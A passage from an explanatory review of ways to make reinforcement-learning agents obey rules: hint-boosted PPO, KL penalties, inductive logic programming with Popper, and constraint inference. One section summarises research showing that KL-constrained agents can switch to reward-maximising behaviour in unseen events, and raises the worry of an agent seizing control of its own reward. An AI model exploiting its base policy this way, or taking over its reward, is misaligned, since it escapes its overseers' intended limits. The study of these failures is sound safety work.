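In *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026) tried two ways of giving such hints to PPO. The first raises the probability of suggested actions while the agent collects experience. The second adds a term to the training loss that pulls the policy towards the rules. In the largest DoorKey grid, with four keys, only the first came close to the best possible return. In two harder tasks in a simulated office, the second learned more slowly but ended with the highest returns. In a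 task where the agent had to touch moving balls in a given order, the second did worse than PPO without hints. Murari and colleagues conclude that raising the probabilities helps the agent find a solution, while the extra loss term helps it consolidate one.

Neither method enforces the rules. The first at most doubles the odds of a suggested action, so a robot that is equally likely to wait or drive on at a red light would still drive on at least a third of the time when the rule suggests waiting. Murari and colleagues note that complete confidence in the rules would turn the second method into a shield, which they avoid because it would limit the search for better policies. That is sensible when the rules are an incomplete guide to doing a task, but a complete rule about what the agent must never do calls for a shield.

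### Starting from a policy that follows the rules

Reward training can also start from a policy that already behaves well, such as a clone, so that the agent doesn't have to discover the task by trial and error.

In *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026) trained a network alongside a logic program that chose between ready-made skills, such as climbing a ladder. They then removed the program and continued with ordinary reward training. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player should climb to the top floor, but punching enemies on the ground floor earns quick points. An agent trained by PPO alone scored 14,592 and never reached the second floor. A PPO agent that had trained with the logic program and still acted together with it scored 5,351 but reached the fourth floor in half its runs. A DQN pretrained on the program's experience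 reached the fourth floor in every run after the program was removed.

After the second stage of training, without the program, the PPO network scored 131,842. It presumably kept climbing, since the agents that stayed on the ground floor never scored far beyond 15,000, but Ye and colleagues report floors only for first-stage agents. In Seaquest, however, the pretrained PPO network scored lower than ordinary PPO, 1,802 against 3,247. Ye and colleagues suspect that the rules or skills were poorly chosen.

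In Kangaroo, the good start leads the agent toward higher long-term reward, whereas stopping at a red light lowers the task reward. If a clone that always stops is then trained on the task reward alone, it gains 0.01 for every light it learns to run, and enough training will remove the habit of stopping. A good start reduces the exploration needed, but the agent keeps obeying the rule only if a penalty, a multiplier or a shield is still in place, or if the training keeps the policy close to the clone.

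### Staying close to the clone

The usual way to keep a policy $\pi$ close to a base policy $\pi_0$ is to subtract a second penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and large when $\pi$ often takes actions that $\pi_0$ almost never takes. This objective is common in training language models, where an action is a whole answer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

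$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adds that practical algorithms only approximate the KL-regularized objective.

Suppose a clone enters a crossing on red with probability 0.1%, and treat the red light as a single decision in which driving on is worth 0.01 more than waiting. Reward training raises the probability to about 0.27% with $\beta = 0.01$, and to 96% with $\beta = 0.001$. The formula has no term for the rule, so the outcome depends entirely on how $\beta$ compares with the extra reward for a violation.

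If the base policy were the oracle, the probability of breaking a rule would start at exactly zero and stay there for any $\beta$. The clone is a network that gives every action a nonzero probability, so staying close to it is a weaker constraint than staying close to the oracle.

### How much a predictor leaves open

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this weakness becomes serious with capable agents. It considers a base policy trained to predict what a trusted policy, such as a careful human, would do. This training makes the base policy give high probability to what the trusted policy does. The KL penalty also relies on the base policy giving low probability to everything the trusted policy would never do, which the training doesn't guarantee.

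The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrations and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Any program that fits the demonstrations can be altered by adding an instruction to switch to earning as much reward as possible if event $E$ happens. If $E$ has never happened, the altered program fits the demonstrations exactly as well as the original. It is $\Delta$ bits longer, where $\Delta$ is small if the event and the reward are easy to describe. The predictor must therefore give the altered programs at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the originals.

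When $E$ happens, an agent can switch to maximising reward while keeping its total KL divergence to no more than about $\Delta$ bits. For example, suppose no demonstration shows a red light in snow, and "drive through red lights when it snows" takes 20 extra bits to describe. The predictor then gives this behaviour a probability of about one in a million. A limit of 20 bits on the agent's total divergence therefore permits it, even though the demonstrator would always have stopped.

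More demonstrations help little. As they cover more events, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also trained a language model by reward while keeping it close to its base model, Mixtral-8x7B. The base model tended not to assign very low probabilities to simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports part of their argument, but they say it doesn't show that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in practice, and that their systems were too weak to exhibit the predicted failure precisely.

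Other reasons for caution about the conclusion are that the ideal predictor cannot be computed and that a trained network may treat new situations quite differently. The theorem also proves only that a harmful policy exists within the limit, not that training will find it.

The $\beta$ needed also depends on how much reward the agent gains by breaking the rule. Twenty bits are 13.9 nats, the unit used in the formula above, so with a gain of 0.01 per red light, any $\beta$ above about 0.0007 makes the switch unprofitable. If the gain were 1, $\beta$ would have to exceed 0.07, which would also hold back useful improvements. The argument is therefore strongest where breaking the rule brings an extremely large reward. Cohen and colleagues worry about such a case, an agent that could take control of its own reward.

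Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any event, is a worse choice than the KL divergence. A limit of 0.1 on this distance would let the robot break the rule in one episode in ten, even if the base policy were the oracle.

Instead, they propose a base policy that asks the demonstrator for help when it is uncertain, so that it doesn't have to spread its probability over everything the demonstrator might do. In theory this avoids the problem, but the method is too demanding to compute exactly, and they could not test it. An oracle could give this help, as it does in DAgger, if its rules cover the new situation.

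## Experiments with inductive logic programming as the imitator

An ILP system can clone the oracle from the same recorded actions that a network would learn from. It returns rules instead of weights, and if the rules are short enough, people can read them and check them for every possible input. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduced Popper, the ILP system used in two of the experiments in this section.

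### Four attempts to find the waiting rule

Popper repeatedly generates a candidate program, tests it on the examples and, if the program fails, uses the failure to rule out other programs without testing them. A program that covers a negative example is too general. Adding rules or removing conditions would leave that example covered, so Popper discards all such generalisations. A program that misses a positive example is too specific, so Popper discards its specialisations, such as versions with extra conditions.

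The five states from the robot's episode are enough to show how the loop works. The robot should wait in s18 (crossing ahead, light red) but not in s1 (distant light red), s19 and s38 (crossing ahead, light green) or s51 (goal ahead). The background knowledge uses the predicates `enters`, `red` and `green`, and the language bias allows two variables, S for the state and C for the crossing. Popper tests the shortest programs first, so it begins with rules that have one condition, though the order of these rules may vary.

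| Attempt | Rule | Robot waits in | Result | What Popper discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `wait(S) :- green(C, S)` | s19, s38 | too general and too specific | programs containing this rule, and single rules that add conditions to it |
| 2 | `wait(S) :- red(C, S)` | s1, s18 | too general | programs containing this rule |
| 3 | `wait(S) :- enters(S, C)` | s18, s19, s38 | too general | programs containing this rule |
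| 4 | `wait(S) :- enters(S, C), red(C, S)` | s18 | fits all examples | nothing |

Three predicates allow seven rules with at least one condition. When the "green" rule fails, the learner can also rule out three of the longer ones, so after three failures only the correct rule is left. This makes little difference with seven rules, but two of Cropper and Morel's experiments had about $10^6$ and $10^{16}$ possible rules.

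Popper generates programs with a solver for logical constraints and tests them in Prolog. It always returns a smallest program that fits the examples, where size is the total number of heads and conditions in the program's rules. Testing small programs first also speeds up the search, because their failures rule out more programs. *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) notes that the failures of some program fragments would rule out even more, but Popper never tests these fragments on their own because they are not well-formed programs.

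The smallest program that fits the examples can still be wrong. If the language bias allowed a second crossing variable D, then `wait(S) :- enters(S, C), red(D, S)` would be just as short and also fit all five examples, because the robot only sees the next light. On a road where it could see both lights, this rule would make it stop at a green light whenever the one beyond it was red.

### Why short rules need few examples

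The violation rate of a consistent clone is at most $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, and for logic rules we can count the candidate policies in $\Pi$. With 40 possible conditions and at most four in a rule, there are

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{40}{k} = 1 + 40 + 780 + 9{,}880 + 91{,}390 = 102{,}091$$

possible rules. About 1,450 episodes then guarantee a violation rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. This assumes that the true rule is among the candidates and that the rest of the policy, such as the robot's route, is given. The same formula asked for millions of episodes for a small network.

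Irrelevant conditions add little to the number of episodes needed. With 80 possible conditions, there are 16 times as many rules to search, but the number of episodes rises only to about 1,730 because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. If the policy may consist of two such rules, there are about 5.2 billion pairs, and 2,540 episodes are enough. Allowing many conditions therefore increases computing time much more than the number of demonstrations needed.

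According to Cropper and Dumančić, ILP systems can often learn from a single example, which is far fewer than even 1,450 episodes. The bound has to hold for randomly drawn episodes and for the worst case among the candidate rules. A person who already knows the rule can get by with far fewer examples by choosing ones that eliminate the wrong rules, as the five states do here. But that choice gives the system some of the knowledge it is supposed to learn, and the bound no longer applies because the examples are not a random sample.

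### Ten rules for the motorway

In *Symbolic Imitation Learning*, Sharifi and Fallah (2023) used Popper to learn rules for motorway driving and compared the result with a neural clone. They divided the area around the car into eight sectors. The rules' conditions describe whether a sector is occupied, whether the vehicle in it is faster, slower or about as fast, and whether a lane exists on either side. For each of ten rules, Popper received 25 to 43 candidate conditions and about 1,024 labelled states. It found each rule in 0.3 to 4.1 seconds.

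Five of the rules identify unsafe or dangerous actions, so ILP serves here partly to learn constraints. Moving to the right, for example, is unsafe if a vehicle is alongside or there is no lane. Staying in the lane is dangerous if a faster vehicle is too close behind. Two more rules determine when to prefer the left or the right lane. The last three control speed by choosing whether the car approaches its desired speed, matches the vehicle in front or brakes. The braking rule is:

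```
brake :- front_isBusy, frontVel_isLower, not(frontDist_isSafe).
```

At each step, the program removes the unsafe and dangerous actions and uses the preference rules to choose among the rest. Sharifi and Fallah wrote further rules by hand to connect the learned ones, as well as the formulas that convert a speed decision into an acceleration.

The neural baseline had two hidden layers of 128 units. It learned from more than 160,000 pairs of state and human action in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. It chose only the lane, and hand-written rules controlled the vehicle's speed. The test had 50 episodes on a 2,100-metre stretch, with traffic from the same recordings. The network had trained only on traffic moving from left to right in the images, so the opposite direction was not in its training data.

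| | Network, left to right | Rules, left to right | Network, right to left | Rules, right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Lane changes | 3 | 40 | 4 | 38 |
| Average distance (m) | 1,998 | 2,100 | 1,976 | 2,100 |
| Average speed (km/h) | 110.2 | 116.6 | 109.2 | 116.4 |

The car with logic rules drove faster and had no collisions in 50 episodes, although that is too few to rule out a collision rate of a few percent. Sharifi and Fallah conclude that their method is safer, more efficient and better at generalising than neural imitation.

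### Two learners with different teachers

This result is hard to credit to ILP, because the two methods were trained on different information. Sharifi and Fallah labelled Popper's examples from their own knowledge of driving. For the rule about unsafe moves to the right, they marked each state in which such a move would be unsafe. The network received no such labels and had to infer what is unsafe from the actions of human drivers, who keep their lane almost all the time. A network can therefore achieve a low loss by almost never changing lanes, just as the crossing robot can by always moving forward. This network changed lanes only three times in 50 episodes.

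Judging by the numbers of examples, Popper probably had little left to infer. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and for five of the ten rules, the number of positive examples exactly matches the number of combinations that satisfy the finished rule. The rule for an unsafe move to the right applies if the sector is occupied or the lane is missing, which is true in three quarters of all combinations, and it had 768 positive examples. The rule that prefers the right lane needs five conditions at once, which is true in one combination out of 32, and it had 32 positive examples.

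If the examples were such a list, Popper compressed a table that already held the answer for every combination, and a lookup table would have made the same decisions. The rules would be easier to read than the table but no safer. Sharifi and Fallah also report 100% accuracy for every rule, but they measured it on the examples Popper learned from.

The inputs differed as well. The network received the relative positions of eight neighbouring vehicles and the car's own speed, but no direct information about the neighbours' speeds or whether a lane existed. The learned rules for dangerous lane changes depend on whether a vehicle behind is faster, which was not among the network's inputs.

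In the left-to-right test, the network collided six times but changed lanes only three times, so at least three collisions must have had a cause other than a bad lane change. The network may have stayed in its lane as a faster vehicle approached from behind. If the surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths, they could not have braked for a car that was not in the recording.

The results from the reverse direction are weak evidence about generalisation. Conditions such as "left" and "front" describe the road from the car's point of view, so they mean the same in both directions. A network could also use inputs defined relative to the car. The increase from six to eight collisions could also be due to chance.

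To separate the effect of the learner from that of the teacher, researchers would need to train both an ILP system and a neural network on both the hand-labelled states and the recorded human actions, with the same conditions as inputs. The outputs of the network trained on the labelled states would replace the ten rules, while the rest of the program stayed the same. If this network also avoided collisions, the labels and conditions would explain the result better than the use of ILP does. The ILP system trained on human actions would have to tolerate noise, because two drivers can act differently in the same situation.

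### One example against many trials

In *One-Shot Learning of Autonomous Behaviour*, Varghese, Cyrus and colleagues (2025) compared ILP with reinforcement learning on mazes and on obstacle avoidance for mobile robots. Their ILP system, PyGol, learned from a single positive example and what they call minimal background knowledge. The reinforcement learner was ExpGen-PPO, which diversifies the agent's experience to help it generalise to new tasks. Both systems trained in simple environments without obstacles and were then tested with obstacles. PyGol's solutions generalised in both domains. ExpGen-PPO performed similarly but needed more training and far more exploration.

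One example without obstacles contains no information about how to handle them. That knowledge must have come from the ILP system's background knowledge or language bias. For example, if a predicate for "move to the next cell" is true only when the cell is free, every rule that uses it will avoid obstacles.

The crossing robot could benefit in the same way. If its background knowledge contained a predicate `legal_step`, which is false for any step into a crossing on red, one demonstration on a road without lights would be enough for it to learn "take legal steps towards the goal". The robot would then stop at the first red light it met, but only because a programmer had written the rule into the predicate.

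PyGol therefore needed less experience than ExpGen-PPO, given what its designers supplied, but its final behaviour was no better. A fairer test would give ExpGen-PPO the same help, for instance by blocking every move that the predicates exclude. If ExpGen-PPO still needed much more exploration, we could attribute the difference to how the two systems learn.

### Learning an oracle's building rules

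In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) labelled the examples with an oracle, a planner that built towers of blocks on a 3 × 3 grid by following hand-written rules. Each tower had to have stone at the bottom, then brick, glass and wood. One tower stood in the centre and the others next to it. The negative examples contained mistakes, such as a stone block on top of a glass one or a tower in the wrong place. Popper could therefore learn from violations, which never appear in a log of an oracle's own actions. All the violations happened in simulation.

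Popper learned the task in three parts: which material belongs at each level, what counts as a tower, and where towers may stand. After each part, Borys and Stepanova added the learned rules to the background knowledge for the next. The tower rule is recursive. A single block is a tower if its material suits its level, and a longer list of blocks is a tower if the lowest block suits its level and the others form a tower that starts one level higher. This definition works for any height, as long as the background knowledge specifies the material for each level.

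The training towers had two or three blocks. The test also required a tower of four, with unfamiliar blocks and different building sites. Borys and Stepanova had left wood out of the training demonstrations and instead stated in the background knowledge that it belongs at the fourth level. The learned rules could use this fact immediately, whereas a network would normally need further training.

Popper needed an average of 243 examples to recover all the rules and reach every goal: 40 for the materials, 166 for the towers and 37 for the sites. When Borys and Stepanova chose the examples by hand, 77 were enough. There were fewer demonstrations than examples, since one demonstration can provide examples for several rules. Because the task and the learner stayed the same, this two-thirds reduction in examples illustrates how much a well-informed teacher can contribute.

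Popper sometimes reached the test goals with rules that were not logically equivalent to the true ones. A success rate on test tasks can therefore overstate how often a system has found the true rule. The evaluation also has no neural baseline trained on the same examples, so it doesn't show how many fewer examples ILP needs than a neural network.

### Logic rules that start from images

Popper needs facts such as "the light is red" as inputs, but a robot's camera produces pixels. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAIL, which combines a neural network that reads the screen of an Atari game with logic rules that choose the action. People wrote the predicates and rules for each game. GRAIL uses behaviour cloning only to learn how much weight to give each rule, and it doesn't discover new rules.

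The perception network estimates the probability of each fact, for example that the player is close to an enemy. It learns from correct facts supplied by a program that extracts the objects in the game. Another network learns from eye-tracking data to predict where a human player looks. While the policy trains, GRAIL multiplies the probability $v_i$ of each fact by the share $s_i$ of the predicted gaze that falls on the objects involved:

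$$v_i^{\text{new}} = v_i\,s_i$$

Facts about objects that the player ignores therefore have less influence. GRAIL then applies the rules, replacing "and" and "or" with arithmetic, and adjusts their weights to make the recorded human actions more likely. The eye-tracking data is privileged information, since nobody records it when the trained agent plays.

The table gives average scores over 50 test runs. All methods learned from the recorded games of one person.

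| Game | Neural clone | Neural clone with gaze mask | Logic rules without gaze | GRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 306 ± 224 | 251 ± 153 | 2,519 ± 1,489 | 6,308 ± 3,766 |
| Seaquest | 139 ± 39 | 182 ± 61 | 454 ± 273 | 502 ± 217 |
| Freeway | 29.7 ± 1.2 | 27.5 ± 1.5 | 24.6 ± 1.3 | 30.0 ± 0.4 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the gaze data, because the two versions share the same architecture and rules. Gaze made a large difference in Asterix and a small one in Seaquest. Trained on 10% of the demonstrations, GRAIL outscored the gaze-free version trained on all of them.

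The comparison with the neural clones doesn't isolate the effect of cloning with logic, because the logic systems also had hand-written rules and training labels for the objects on the screen, while the clones had to learn everything from the images and actions. A useful control would be an agent that follows the same rules with equal weights and has never seen a demonstration. Comparing its score with GRAIL's would show how much of GRAIL's lead came from imitation and how much from the hand-written rules.

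Hand-written rules can also conflict with the demonstrations. In Asterix, the version without gaze got worse with more data, and Prabhakar and colleagues suspect that the rules did not match how the person played. In Freeway, the same version scored lower than every neural clone.

Gaze is also a risky guide to rules, because an experienced driver may notice a red light without looking straight at it. If only 10% of the predicted gaze falls on the light, a perception network that is 98% sure the light is red will pass on a probability of 0.098. This might not affect the score in a game, but it could weaken the one fact that obeying the rule depends on.

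### Logic policies learned by reward

An agent can learn logic rules without a demonstrator. In relational reinforcement learning, the agent describes states and actions in terms of objects and their relations, such as "block a is on block b", and learns its policy by trial and error. The policy can work with more objects than the agent met in training because its rules refer to "any block" rather than to particular blocks.

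Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to write such rules. For each action, the network gives every possible condition a probability of belonging to the rule, and the system samples a rule from these probabilities. The probabilities of the selected conditions also serve as weights. If a rule has $m$ conditions with weights $w_j$, and $y_j$ is 1 when condition $j$ is true and 0 otherwise, its score is

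$$z = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j y_j - m + 1\Big)$$

Suppose the rule for waiting contains "a crossing is ahead" with weight 0.8 and "its light is red" with weight 0.7. When both are true, the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 + 1 = 0.5. When only one is true, the score is 0. The agent is more likely to choose actions with higher scores, and training favours the conditions that lead to more reward. After training, the agent keeps a fixed set of rules that people can read without interpreting the network.

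The reward still determines which rules the agent learns. Without a penalty for running red lights, the best logic policy for the crossing robot is to always move forward. Anyone who reads this policy will notice that it doesn't depend on the lights, which is much harder to see in a network's weights.

In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025), a relational learner can also query a human expert. After each round of training, it asks about the state in which its policy is most uncertain, up to a fixed number of queries. The expert answers with a condition and one or more preferred actions, for example "if oxygen is low, move up" in the submarine game Seaquest. The advice applies in every state that meets the condition, but the learner follows it only some of the time, which limits the damage from bad advice.

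DAgger instead queries the expert about every state the learner reaches. Selecting states by uncertainty saves a person's time, but it can miss the mistakes that matter most. A robot that always drives through red lights is not uncertain about them, so this method might never query the expert about one. There is little reason to take this risk when the expert is an oracle that needs very little time or computation to answer.

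### Noise, numbers and missing predicates

A single wrong label can make Popper discard the correct rule. Suppose one state with a green light ahead has the label "wait". The correct rule doesn't cover this example, so Popper rejects the rule as too specific. It will then return a more complicated program that covers the mistake or find no program at all. Sharifi and Fallah name noise as a drawback of their method.

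According to Cropper and Morel, the older system Aleph tolerates noise, and so does ILASP3, which can attach a penalty to each example and accept some errors while minimizing the total penalty. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) modifies Popper's loop to handle noisy examples. An oracle's clone can still face noise if a camera misreads the state, even though the oracle makes no labelling errors.

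Numbers are another difficulty for ILP systems. The braking rule from the motorway experiment depends on whether the distance to the vehicle in front is safe, and people had to decide which distances count as safe. If they set the threshold too low, the rule will look correct and still cause collisions. ILP systems can use arithmetic supplied as background knowledge, such as the predicate that fitted circles to flight paths in the 1990s, but finding the right threshold is harder. Borys and Stepanova also had to use discrete features, because Popper cannot use raw continuous ones.

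Bueff and Belle (2023), in *Deep Inductive Logic Programming meets Reinforcement Learning*, developed a system that learns the thresholds together with the rules. It replaces the test "x is greater than $\ell$" with a smooth function:

$$\sigma\big(c(x-\ell)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c(x-\ell)}}$$

The result is near 0 when $x$ is well below $\ell$ and near 1 when $x$ is well above $\ell$, and a larger $c$ makes the step steeper. Because the function is smooth, training can gradually adjust $\ell$ to improve the reward. Bueff and Belle obtained readable policies for balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. For rules that involve squares or sines, they supplied those functions themselves.

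Systems that convert images to facts, such as GRAIL, remove the need for symbolic input but add errors. If the crossing robot has a perfect waiting rule but mistakes 2% of red lights for green, it will break the rule in about 2% of episodes. Golivand and colleagues point out that the conversion also loses information, since many images can map to the same facts. If the facts omit something needed to choose the right action, no rule built from them can recover it.

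The hardest part to automate is the choice of predicates and language bias. Cropper and Dumančić call choosing an appropriate language bias a major challenge. Borys and Stepanova chose the predicates, the three learning targets and the limits on the rules by hand, and they warn that Popper may find no solution in a reasonable time if these choices allow too many possible rules. Patsantzis's *Self-Supervised Inductive Logic Programming* presents an algorithm for problems where nobody has prepared a specific background theory or negative examples. The algorithm learns from a few labelled positive examples and, if available, unlabelled examples.

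When the expert is an oracle, its source code may already contain the right predicates. The crossing oracle checks the two conditions that Popper needs: whether the next step enters a crossing and whether the light is red. But anyone who can read these conditions in the code can also copy them into the robot as a shield, without any learning. ILP is more useful when nobody can read the expert's rules, as with a trained network or a human driver, but those experts also make mistakes and may rely on conditions that nobody has thought to supply as predicates.

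## Inferring the rules from demonstrations, then training by reward

A penalty, a multiplier or a shield needs a written rule. If nobody has one, researchers can use constraint inference to try to recover it from the demonstrations. They then train a policy by reward under the inferred rule, so the agent doesn't have to copy the expert's individual actions.

### Looking for rewards that the expert gave up

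The usual method is a loop. For the crossing robot, it would go like this:

1. Train a robot on the task reward alone. It drives through every light and earns slightly more than the oracle.
2. Compare its episodes with the demonstrations and look for profitable actions that the expert never took. Here, that is "forward" in front of a red light.
3. Propose a rule that forbids these actions and permits everything in the demonstrations.
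4. Retrain the robot under this rule and go back to step 2.

In the second round the robot waits at red lights and no longer earns any reward the expert gave up, so the loop stops. If the first proposal had covered only the light at row 18, the retrained robot would have run the light at row 37, and the next round would have widened the rule. A rule against entering any crossing would fail immediately, because the expert enters crossings on green.

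Baert, Leroux and Simoens, in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, made a single pass through these steps in a simple navigation task. They trained a network to reproduce the states that experts visited, so it reproduced unfamiliar states poorly. They then trained an agent without the constraint and used the states it visited that the network reproduced poorly as examples of forbidden states. A second network learned from these examples the rule that states with $x < 10.9$ and $y > 7.6$ are forbidden. The overlap with the true forbidden area was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match.

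They also tested demonstrators who sometimes took the forbidden shortcut. The overlap fell to 0.81 when 10% of the demonstrations broke the rule, 0.67 at 20% and 0.40 at 30%. At 30%, the inferred rule applied only above $y = 13.8$, which left much of the forbidden area open.

### Forbidden or just unnecessary

Many actions never appear in the oracle's log, and most of them are legal. Entering on red would gain the oracle a point, waiting on green would lose it one, and stepping into the next column would lose it two. If we assume that the oracle earns as much reward as the rules allow, we need a rule to explain only why it never enters on red, because the other two actions would lose it points anyway.

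We can infer nothing from the other two absences. Suppose the cell at row 6 of the next column is a flower bed that the robot must not enter. The demonstrations would be the same if the cell were free, because an expert with a goal straight ahead has no reason to go there.

A new demonstration that starts directly below the cell, with the goal straight ahead, would help. If the expert drives through the cell, the cell is permitted, assuming the expert never breaks a rule. If it goes around and loses two points, the cell is probably forbidden, but it might instead be physically blocked, or the expert might dislike it for a reason that our reward function omits. Knowing how the environment works would rule out a physical block. Knowing that the rules concern only traffic lights would settle the question without any new demonstrations.

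Repeated demonstrations help less than varied ones. If the expert chooses at random between two equally short routes, the chance that ten demonstrations all avoid a given route is about one in a thousand. But a program may always break ties in the same way, and then even a thousand repeated demonstrations are no evidence of a rule. When the expert is an oracle, we can get varied demonstrations by running it from any starting cell.

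### When the expert's reward is unknown

The loop assumes that we know the reward the expert was seeking. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies demonstrators who have different, unknown goals but share constraints. For example, one driver turns left and another turns right, but both keep a safe distance.

Their method, CoCoRL, summarises each demonstrating policy $\pi_i$ by a list $\mathbf f(\pi_i)$ of the average totals of chosen features, such as the time spent above a certain speed. It treats a policy as safe if its totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals:

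$$\mathcal S = \Big\{\pi : \mathbf f(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i),\quad \lambda_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1\Big\}$$

Suppose one safe demonstrator spends 2 seconds per trip in a restricted zone and another spends 6. A policy that averages 4 seconds must also be within the budget, whatever the budget is. The same argument works for any cost that is a weighted sum of the features. The method therefore guarantees safety even when the rewards are unknown, if every demonstrator was safe and the features can express the constraint.

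Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set has this guarantee. For any policy outside $\mathcal S$, some rewards and constraints would make all the demonstrations optimal and the policy unsafe. In the crossing task, a feature counting the steps spent waiting on green would be zero in every demonstration, so CoCoRL would forbid waiting on green as strictly as entering on red. This restriction is harmless unless the robot has to wait on green to let an ambulance pass.

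Inverse reinforcement learning, the older approach, looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. It can represent a rule only as a penalty in that reward, and the size of the penalty may be wrong for another task. A penalty of 2 points stops the robot from running a light to save one point, but not in a task where it loses 5 points with each step. Lindner and colleagues suggest this is probably why their inverse reinforcement learning baselines broke more constraints on new tasks.

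They tested all the methods on 10 × 10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could enter only a limited number of times. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently found safe policies, while none of the inverse reinforcement learning baselines did. They also included an idealised imitator, which stored the demonstrating policies themselves and chose the best one for each new reward. This imitator performed exactly as well as CoCoRL, even with new goals. It became unsafe only when it was transferred from a grid where a fifth of the agent's actions were random to one with no randomness.

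The advantage over imitation was clearer in a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. After demonstrations of left and right turns only, CoCoRL could learn to drive straight on, a task for which the imitator had no stored policy. When aggressive drivers replaced the defensive ones in the simulator, only the imitator became unsafe. But CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When its optimiser found no policy in the safe set, it used a default controller that stopped before the intersection and earned no reward, which makes some of its safety record less impressive.

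### Rules that people can read and override

Logic-based methods use the same loop but propose rules that people can check. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert et al., 2023), an inductive logic programming system produced a short program of constraints for a traffic simulator and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A model-free learner then used the program to train faster and avoid violations during and after training.

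Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, added a way to make exceptions. Their system trains a deep Q-network, then looks for a state and action that the network considers best but the expert never chose. An ILP system, ACUITY, generalises this example into a rule, and the network trains again with a penalty on everything the rule covers. People can step in to reject a rule or supply a further example. In the traffic simulator SUMO, the system learned to stay on the road and to obey traffic lights. With the variables renamed, the rule for lights is:

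```
invalid(P) :- at(P, X, Y), go(P, D), atJunction(X, Y, D),
              traffic_light(P, red).
```

The crossing rule, written as a prohibition, makes any state-action pair P invalid if the car at position (X, Y) would enter a junction in direction D on a red light.

Newer rules carry larger penalties, so they can act as exceptions to older ones. Deane and Ray gave the system new demonstrations in which the expert left the road to avoid a pothole. The system learned a rule against driving into the pothole, and the agent then left the road too, because the penalty for that was smaller. With a hard rule against leaving the road, the agent could not have reached its goal.

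This is useful for rules that have exceptions, but the order in which a system learns rules is a poor guide to their importance. If the crossing robot learned about red lights first and about avoiding puddles later, it might drive through a red light to avoid a puddle. A hard rule should be exempt from this ranking.

The evidence on performance is mostly comparative. In *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Deane and Ray report that their method learned hard constraints more efficiently and accurately than existing methods in simulated traffic. Deane's doctoral thesis, *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction*, extended the tests to a Pacman game, where Symplex followed the rules about as well as earlier work that used hand-written rules. This is a good result for a system that had to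 learn the rules, but it does not show that violations were rare.

### Drawing boxes around the expert's behaviour

A one-class decision tree learns from examples of a single class, here the expert's behaviour. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) used such trees to find the intervals of each feature where the expert's data is dense. These intervals form a set of boxes. Anything outside the boxes counts as forbidden, and their boundaries translate directly into logic rules. Baert and colleagues then trained a policy with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier.

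The boxes forbid far too much, so Baert and colleagues removed the rules that the learner rarely broke during training. They reasoned that because the learner seeks reward, a rule it rarely breaks probably covers an area that offers none. This leaves a shorter list for the current task, but it doesn't show that the deleted rules were false. The crossing robot would never enter the flower bed, so this method would delete the rule against entering it, and the robot would need that rule as soon as its goal moved.

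The paper builds on CoCoRL, the method of Lindner and colleagues, who showed that mixtures of safe policies are safe. It describes the union of boxes as convex, but two boxes can form an L, which is not convex, so CoCoRL's safety guarantee does not carry over.

Baert and colleagues tested whether rules learned in one setting worked in another. Two simulated robots, a simple one and a car-like one, had to reach a goal or push a box to it while avoiding hazards. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average reward and average true cost after training.

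| Robot and task in training | Rules from the same robot and task | Rules from the other robot | Rules from the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goal | 13.9 / 27.9 | 12.2 / 41.0 | 0.5 / 4.5 |
| Car, reach goal | 15.1 / 33.7 | 4.9 / 35.1 | 0.3 / 14.4 |
| Simple robot, push box | 0.6 / 26.2 | 0.5 / 25.7 | 0.6 / 54.5 |
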